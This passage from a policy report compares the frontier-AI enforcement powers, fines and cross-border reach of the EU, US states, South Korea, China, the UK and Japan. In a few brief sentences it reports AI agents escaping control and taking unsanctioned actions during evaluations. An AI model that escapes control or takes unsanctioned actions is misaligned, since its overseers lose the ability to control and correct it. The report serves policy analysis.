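The European Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Under its procedural regulation, each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. This gives a small office time to build a difficult case, but a developer may not be fined for a bad release until it has released several more models.

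Christoph sees an advantage in having one enforcer. Critics have said that some of the national authorities enforcing the EU's data protection law are inconsistent and lack resources. A single office avoids that problem, but if the Commission hesitates for political reasons, no national authority can take over a case against a frontier developer. Businesses that build on a model can at least lodge a formal complaint against its developer, a channel Mondaq expects to become more important.

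### Reports to one office, lawsuits from another

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers. If an employee revealed that the water-plant model's safeguards were much weaker than the company had claimed, the attorney general would gather evidence and ask a court for a civil penalty. The court would set the penalty based on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not give any official the power to order the developer to repair the safeguards.

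Separating the office that receives reports from the one that punishes can encourage companies to be candid. This works in aviation because pilots who report promptly to NASA generally avoid a penalty. SB 53 includes no such leniency for developers, so California has separated the two offices but gained little candor from it.

New York placed its AI office, DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to examining large companies and writing detailed rules for them. But the largest penalties under the RAISE Act require a lawsuit by the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to large developers that, for example, fail to report an incident or don't follow their own framework.

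A separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to certain failures to file and to false information in disclosure statements. It requires notice and a hearing, according to National Law Review. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that makes over $500 million. The state can also take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how, according to The Paypers. Members of the public can't sue for a breach of the RAISE Act, but the act doesn't affect their other legal claims.

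### Ministries and existing regulators

South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's premises if it suspects a breach of the AI Basic Act. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that failed to assess its model's risks would be fined only if it disobeyed the ministry's order to correct the failure.

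China's Cyberspace Administration can refuse a filing, summon a company's managers, order corrections or suspend a service. The Interim Measures mostly rely on other laws for fines. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases, and the data protection law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious misuse of personal data. A company can appeal to a court, but it will need the same regulator's acceptance for its next public service, which gives the regulator leverage beyond the fines.

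The United Kingdom's existing regulators can impose much larger fines, but only within their own fields. The Information Commissioner can fine a company up to 4% of worldwide turnover for misusing personal data, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine up to 10% under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. The water-plant model would be harder to deal with, because no regulator has a specific power over a developer whose model is good at attacking water companies' networks. Officials could, however, act against a water company that neglected its network security.

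Japan's enforcement goes no further than guidance or advice, although other laws still apply if a company's model harms someone. It therefore relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. A domestic company with public contracts may want this much more than a foreign developer that sells its model only online.

The table compares the powers that apply to frontier models. The British fines depend on a breach of another law.

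| Jurisdiction | Who acts | Strongest order | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office and Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Attorney general, through a court | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general, through a court; DIGIT oversees filings | None against an unsafe model | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
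| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Stop or correct a violation | 30 million won |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, with other authorities | Refuse a filing or suspend a service | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; more for personal data |
| United Kingdom | Existing sector regulators | Varies by sector | None specific to frontier models; 4% for data protection, 10% for online safety |
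| Japan | National government | None | None |

### When a fine outweighs the profit

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion can earn an extra €50 million by releasing a model early, without finishing the tests it is legally bound to carry out. If it considers only money, a fine will deter it when

chance of being fined × size of the fine > profit from the breach

The maximum EU fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. It deters the developer once the chance of receiving it exceeds about 8% (€50 million divided by €600 million).

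In New York, the developer would owe at most $1 million for a first violation. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would keep about 98% of the profit, treating a dollar as equal to a euro. After a $3 million penalty for a later violation, it would keep 94%. These penalties are too small to deter the early release on their own.

The EU result depends heavily on assuming that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. If it instead imposed a fine of 0.5% of turnover, or €100 million, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 50% for the expected fine to outweigh the developer's gain. A fine below €50 million would leave the developer with a profit even if it were certain.

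Delay also weakens the fine. If the developer expects to pay in five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, a €600 million fine is equivalent to about €373 million today. The chance of being fined would then have to exceed about 13% for the fine to deter the developer.

In New York, a developer that released a model early could face a larger total penalty if it had also published a misleading report and broken several promises in its framework. The total would exceed the profit only if there were 18 violations, one at $1 million and 17 at $3 million. A court might accept that many if it treated each broken promise or each day as a separate violation, but the developer would argue that it had made a single decision.

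An order to withdraw a model from the market can cost a developer more than a fine. If the model earned €5 million a day, a 30-day withdrawal would cost €150 million, three times the profit from the early release. The Commission can order a withdrawal, but California and New York cannot do so under their frontier laws.

A lawsuit could also damage the developer's reputation. If customers responded by cancelling contracts worth 1% of its turnover, the developer would lose €200 million in sales. New York's law could therefore deter the developer despite its low penalties, if customers cared about the breach and had another supplier. A hospital group might switch, but most people who use a chatbot for homework would probably never hear about the case.

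A pending federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would instead impose daily penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, which also reports the penalty. At the maximum rate, a single violation would have to last 200 days to cost $50 million. Daily penalties suit a continuing failure, such as weak security, better than a release that happens on one day.

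### Enforcement up to December 2026

#### The EU's first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already quoted a Commission spokesman on the first requests on 26 August. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions.

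In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit better with the spokesman's total of more than 30 companies.

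In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

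Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and Mondaq describes the same rule for certain AI systems that the office supervises. For general-purpose models, however, the developer "shall supply" the information under Article 91. A company that ignored the letter because of its title would take a considerable risk.

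The companies replied, and the AI Office was still studying their answers in early November, ECO reported. By then, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes. The Commission had not announced any fines against model developers by the end of November.

Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties for very large online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months, but did not issue its first fine, €120 million against the same company, until December 2025, about 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the first fine for a frontier developer would come around the end of 2028. Christoph argues that the early proceedings led platforms to take the law more seriously even before any fine, and that the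 AI Office is less well staffed than the team that ran those proceedings.

#### The American states and the Federal Trade Commission

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI concerns the cyberattacks themselves. The suit may show how far older laws reach, but it is unlikely to establish how a court would judge a vague safety framework.

New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. Until then, the unit can rely only on other laws, such as those on consumer fraud. Once the act is in effect, the unit's lawyers can bring cases under it. DIGIT is better placed to notice technical problems, so the law will work well only if the two share what they learn.

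The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a false claim about safety testing could be enough for a case. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead it obtains an order, and a company that breaks the order owes more than $50,000 per violation. An order can last 20 years, which could make it more useful than a single fine.

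#### South Korea and China

South Korea's ministry has promised not to impose fines under the AI Basic Act until at least 22 January 2027, a year after the Act took effect, to give companies time to learn the rules. The maximum fine is 30 million won, so the delay makes little financial difference to a frontier developer, but it postpones the first evidence of how strictly the ministry will interpret the Act.

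Chinese authorities act far more often, though mostly against small services and over content. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. The targets included services without the required filing and tools that put people's faces into pornographic images. The regulator can clearly act quickly and on a large scale, but these cases are little guide to how it would handle a leading developer whose model could attack a power grid.

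### The fight over federal override

The state penalties will apply only while the state laws remain in force. American states introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead and turned to the courts and federal funding after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

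Besides creating the Justice Department task force, Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers too burdensome, and told agencies to look for ways to withhold certain federal funds from states with such laws. It also called for a proposal that Congress override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

The president can't repeal a state law by executive order. A court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The task force can argue that a state law places an unconstitutional burden on trade between the states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork production that mostly affected farmers in other states.

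The order can influence states without a court victory. The GW center credits it with leading Colorado, Utah and Texas to withdraw or narrow legislation, but Illinois still passed its audit law and New York completed the RAISE Act. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors, so they had less political reason to give way.

#### The arguments for and against

Supporters of federal override say a company shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules for one model. Deadlines for reporting an incident already differ, with developers given 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Supporters also object that California's legislature in effect makes rules for people in Texas, who can't vote for it. They add that the federal government has the intelligence agencies and foreign contacts that these risks require, and that conflicting rules could slow American companies in their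 competition with China.

The complaint about 50 sets of state rules is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier models. Only three states have enacted frontier laws of this type, and they share most of their definitions. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. But the burden would grow if ten more states passed laws with different thresholds or audits, so people who make this complaint have a reason to act before that happens.

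Opponents answer that Congress has had three years to pass a frontier law and hasn't. A ban on state laws without a federal replacement would leave developers with no binding safety duties in the United States. States can also try different methods, as Illinois is doing with audits, and Congress can copy what works. State attorneys general add lawyers and budgets that a federal agency would have to replace.

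Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a federal law would contain. According to the GW center, the "Great American AI Act", a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026, would have put much of the three states' approach into federal law and displaced other state rules. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that followed in July, would broaden the reporting duty that applies in California but prevent the state from adding new duties if the federal ones proved too weak.

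Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws stand. States could keep experimenting, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want from a federal law. Another compromise would set uniform duties but let state attorneys general enforce them in court, as Congress did with its law on children's online privacy. That would address the complaint about conflicting rules, but a state that wanted stricter rules would have to persuade Congress.

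None of these bills is likely to settle the matter in its present form. Any that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities may be less willing to displace state laws, but the president can veto a bill that leaves those laws in place.

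## Why countries differ and how far their rules reach

The European Union requires developers to reduce systemic risk, Japan asks them to cooperate, and California holds them to their own safety frameworks. The four common explanations for such differences are whether a country hosts a frontier developer, its legal tradition, industrial rivalry, and its experience of incidents. Each fits only some countries.

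### Four explanations and the cases they miss

Whether a government hosts frontier developers only partly explains how strictly it regulates frontier AI. A host has jobs and tax revenue to lose, which might lead it to regulate lightly. The US federal government does regulate lightly, and the EU, which has no developer at the frontier, imposes the broadest duties. But California is home to most of the leading American developers and passed the first state statute on frontier safety, and China hosts several developers and has the firmest control over release. Hosting also can't explain why South Korea has binding duties and Japan doesn't, since neither has a frontier developer.

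Whether a country hosts frontier AI developers better explains whom its laws bind. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a country can't license or tax a developer based elsewhere. Countries without their own developers mostly regulate the banks, online platforms and public agencies that use the models.

Legal tradition is the second explanation. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces the EU's rules to its commitment to fundamental rights, American policy to a preference for private innovation, and China's to the goal of combining development with social stability. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the contrast between the EU and the US is overstated because both the EU's AI Act and the draft Great American AI Act follow the pattern of product-safety law. Both define the product and the responsible company, require a safety check, and make companies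 report serious incidents. Legal tradition also does not explain why Illinois has a frontier AI law while Texas has none.

Tradition affects how much a rule without penalties can achieve. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, which the government introduced as guidance without naming its target. A foreign developer that needs little from the ministry may take such guidance less seriously.

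Industrial rivalry could push governments to weaken their rules. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) argued that the "AI race" had slowed the AI Act's rollout, amid lobbying by industry and member states. Verdict reported that the chief executives of Airbus and BNP Paribas were among those who urged a pause. The Act's duties for general-purpose models still began on schedule in August 2025. South Korea also wants to compete in AI, but it put binding safety duties in the same statute that supports its industry. Rivalry can also lead to stricter controls, as when the US government restricted exports of two American models.

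In 2026, escapes by AI agents led to the White House accord and California's proposals, but China, the EU, South Korea and California had all passed their main rules before then. The British government, by contrast, had still not introduced a frontier AI bill by autumn, although Schwab and colleagues report that its own AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs.

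The causes probably work together. Hosting affects which companies a government can reach, tradition affects the form of its rules, and rivalry and incidents affect when it acts. This account fits the cases, but there are too few to test it properly.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues covers a larger group: the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It is a working paper, so its figures may change. The researchers proceeded as follows:

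1. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites, using the same set of terms for every jurisdiction.
2. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, and documents that addressed risks specific to such models. They excluded defence, court rulings and most voluntary industry commitments.
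3. They extracted the relevant provisions, normally treating each section of a document as one, and sorted them into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and serious-incident reporting.
4. They coded who bears each duty, and recorded a document's legal status separately from the force of its wording. A Japanese guideline can say "must" without being enforceable in court.
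5. If a complete search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded an absence. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

An AI model helped to extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

The search found 101 documents with 382 provisions, only 85 (22%) of which are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions. The United Kingdom has twelve, but all come from its online safety and criminal laws, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

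| Area | What the study found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
| Evaluation | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Only 6 are in binding law, and 90 of the 136 provide for self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183 provisions, including 127 prohibitions | 56% of the prohibitions don't say who would detect a breach |
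| Serious-incident reporting | 27 provisions | Only 3 set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Eight jurisdictions do not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. In France and Germany, the duty comes only from EU law.

The study also identified 144 responsible bodies, almost four in five of which existed before they took on general-purpose AI. Using an existing regulator saves time because, for example, a financial supervisor already knows its banks and has a channel for their reports. But that channel was built for problems such as data breaches, service outages and suspicious payments, so an AI failure that causes none of these may not trigger a report.

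According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the results section counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty. The paper also treats a Brazilian court resolution as binding law in the text but lists it as soft law in the references, which could affect Brazil's total. These inconsistencies don't change the overall pattern, since developers face very few binding evaluation duties even if South Korea's is included.

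The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, which made the EU likely to look the most complete. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and they warn against generalising from them.

Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a bill from February 2026 would impose mandatory duties on developers, have a regulator accredit AI auditors and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. The bill is still in committee. Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have similarly demanding bills pending, while several countries with stronger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries with weaker AI industries tend to plan more ambitious regulation, but they can't tell from their data.

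### How a rule reaches a developer abroad

A government has four main ways to reach a developer based in another country.

Market access is a regulator's strongest means of reaching foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Commission can order the model off that market. This works because few developers want to lose their European customers. A small country has less leverage because a company may prefer to leave. Even the EU can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

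A local representative gives officials someone to contact. Article 54 of the AI Act requires most non-EU developers to appoint a representative in the Union before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's requests. But the representative can't fix the model, and if the developer has no assets in Europe, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine.

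**Procurement** can make safety a condition of a sale. Japan's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI for government requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, and it requires verification before release and after each major model update. This gives Japan influence that its AI Promotion Act does not provide, but only over foreign developers that want government contracts. Regulated companies can pass similar demands on to their AI providers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI providers' cybersecurity every year.

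**Liability** is hard to enforce across borders. Suppose criminals use the water-plant model to damage pumps in Nairobi. The water company could sue the developer in Kenya, but it would have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the court had jurisdiction. If it won, it might still need an American court to enforce the judgment.

A country can also rely on another regulator's powers. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a government could keep a database of serious incidents, organised by the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office. If Kenya did so, the office could question the developer, test the model or restrict it in Europe. This wouldn't compensate the Nairobi water company, and the office would decide whether to take up the case.

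### Whether strict EU rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of strict EU standards to other markets. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, discusses two conditions for it: the regulated business can't easily move elsewhere, and the company can't cheaply offer different versions in different markets. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term loosely for several separate effects. The two most relevant here are that governments may copy the law and that companies may choose to follow it outside Europe.

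Few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singled out Peru and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The evidence of copying is even weaker for frontier models. None of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name, and most borrowing comes from the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses. Chilean experts told them that a bill closely modelled on the Act was unlikely to advance in its present form.

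Experts disagreed early on about whether companies would follow EU rules outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought large American companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to do so. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted that the rules' effect abroad would be limited.

Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides of the current dispute over what a developer has to change to comply. M. V. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that because customising a model for each market is expensive, the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. Joel Christoph replied in 2026 that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. Data protection rules, by contrast, made companies rebuild the systems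 that stored and processed personal data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries.

The answer depends on the measure, as the water-plant model illustrates.

| Measure | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse requests for attack code | Only by maintaining two versions of the model |
| Filters that block such requests | Yes, by switching them off for users elsewhere |
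| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, because a copy stolen anywhere is equally dangerous |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The developer learns the result for every market but may report it only in Europe |
| Model reports and technical documentation | Yes |
| Delaying release until safeguards improve | Yes, by launching elsewhere first |

Iradukunda's argument is therefore strongest for training and security, and Christoph's for documents. Filters matter a great deal because developers can vary these safety measures by market. Christoph also accepts that frontier models may be an exception if regulators eventually require changes to the model itself, provided the EU specifies those requirements early enough. Researchers could test the dispute by sending the same dangerous requests from European and non-European accounts and comparing the refusals.

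#### CSIS's alternative explanation

CSIS attributes the similarity between the EU's and California's rules to the experts and companies that helped shape both, so the similarity doesn't prove that one copied the other. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began chairing a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and served as vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Some of the civil society groups active on both sides also shared philanthropic funders.

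American policy also influenced the EU's AI Act. CSIS reports that the Act's negotiators used the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order as a benchmark, though they settled on a figure ten times lower. California's SB 53 then served as a model for the New York and Massachusetts bills.

The overlap in people is well documented, but it can't show how much each person changed the text. CSIS also wants Congress to build on the state laws, which is easier to argue if those laws didn't originate in Europe. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that has already written a safety framework for the EU has less reason to oppose a similar duty in California. CSIS acknowledges that the Global South was largely unrepresented in this process. Countries such as Kenya may receive rules, or safeguards, that they had little part in designing.

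### Duplicate duties, mutual recognition and shared reporting

A developer can be subject to several sets of rules for the same model. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that a US state's laws may apply even to a system used in the EU, for example if the provider has its headquarters in that state.

The cost of complying in several countries depends on whether regulators duplicate documents or tests. Suppose a full assessment costs $2 million and ten regulators want one. If they all accept the same tests but each regulator after the first requires $200,000 in extra paperwork, the developer pays $3.8 million. If each requires its own tests, the developer pays $20 million and needs ten times as much of the evaluators' time. A leading developer could afford either, but a small one might avoid some markets. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in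 the Global South* (2026) argues that EU-style rules raise costs in poorer countries and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. This argument supports exempting small firms in those countries, but it gives them little reason to exempt foreign frontier developers.

Under mutual recognition, one regulator would accept an assessment completed under another's rules. Governments would need to agree on four things:

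- **The models covered.** A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below South Korea's threshold. South Korea also applies tests of how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are.
- **What counts as passing.** Most of the evaluation provisions in the study by Schwab and colleagues name a type of test without setting a threshold or defining failure.
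- **Who may carry out the assessment.** A regulator has little reason to accept a foreign company's assessment of itself, so recognition would work better with independent evaluators.
- **The legal power to accept a foreign result, and to stop accepting it.** The EU has a related mechanism for its own laws. Chambers and Partners reports that the Commission can now limit some AI Act requirements where EU rules for a particular sector give equal or better protection.

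Companies can reduce some duplication before governments agree. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) describes a developer's choice between writing its safety documents for Europe alone and writing them so that other regulators can also understand and accept them. The choice is urgent because companies guessing what regulators want may build separate systems that are expensive to combine later.

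Shared incident reporting would be easier, because countries don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable to use the same form. A developer could complete one report, based on the OECD's 29 proposed criteria, and send it through a secure portal by the shortest applicable deadline. Each authority would receive the report only if the incident met that authority's legal definition, unless the developer agreed to wider sharing. Governments would need compatible rules on confidentiality and on the use of reports in court.

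A common form would save developers time, but officials would gain more from having someone compare the reports. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining incidents across developers. Such a body could spot flaws that several companies share, but attackers would want its list of weaknesses. Rival governments are unlikely to share that list, so the first such body would probably include only allies and warn other countries about flaws that developers had already fixed.
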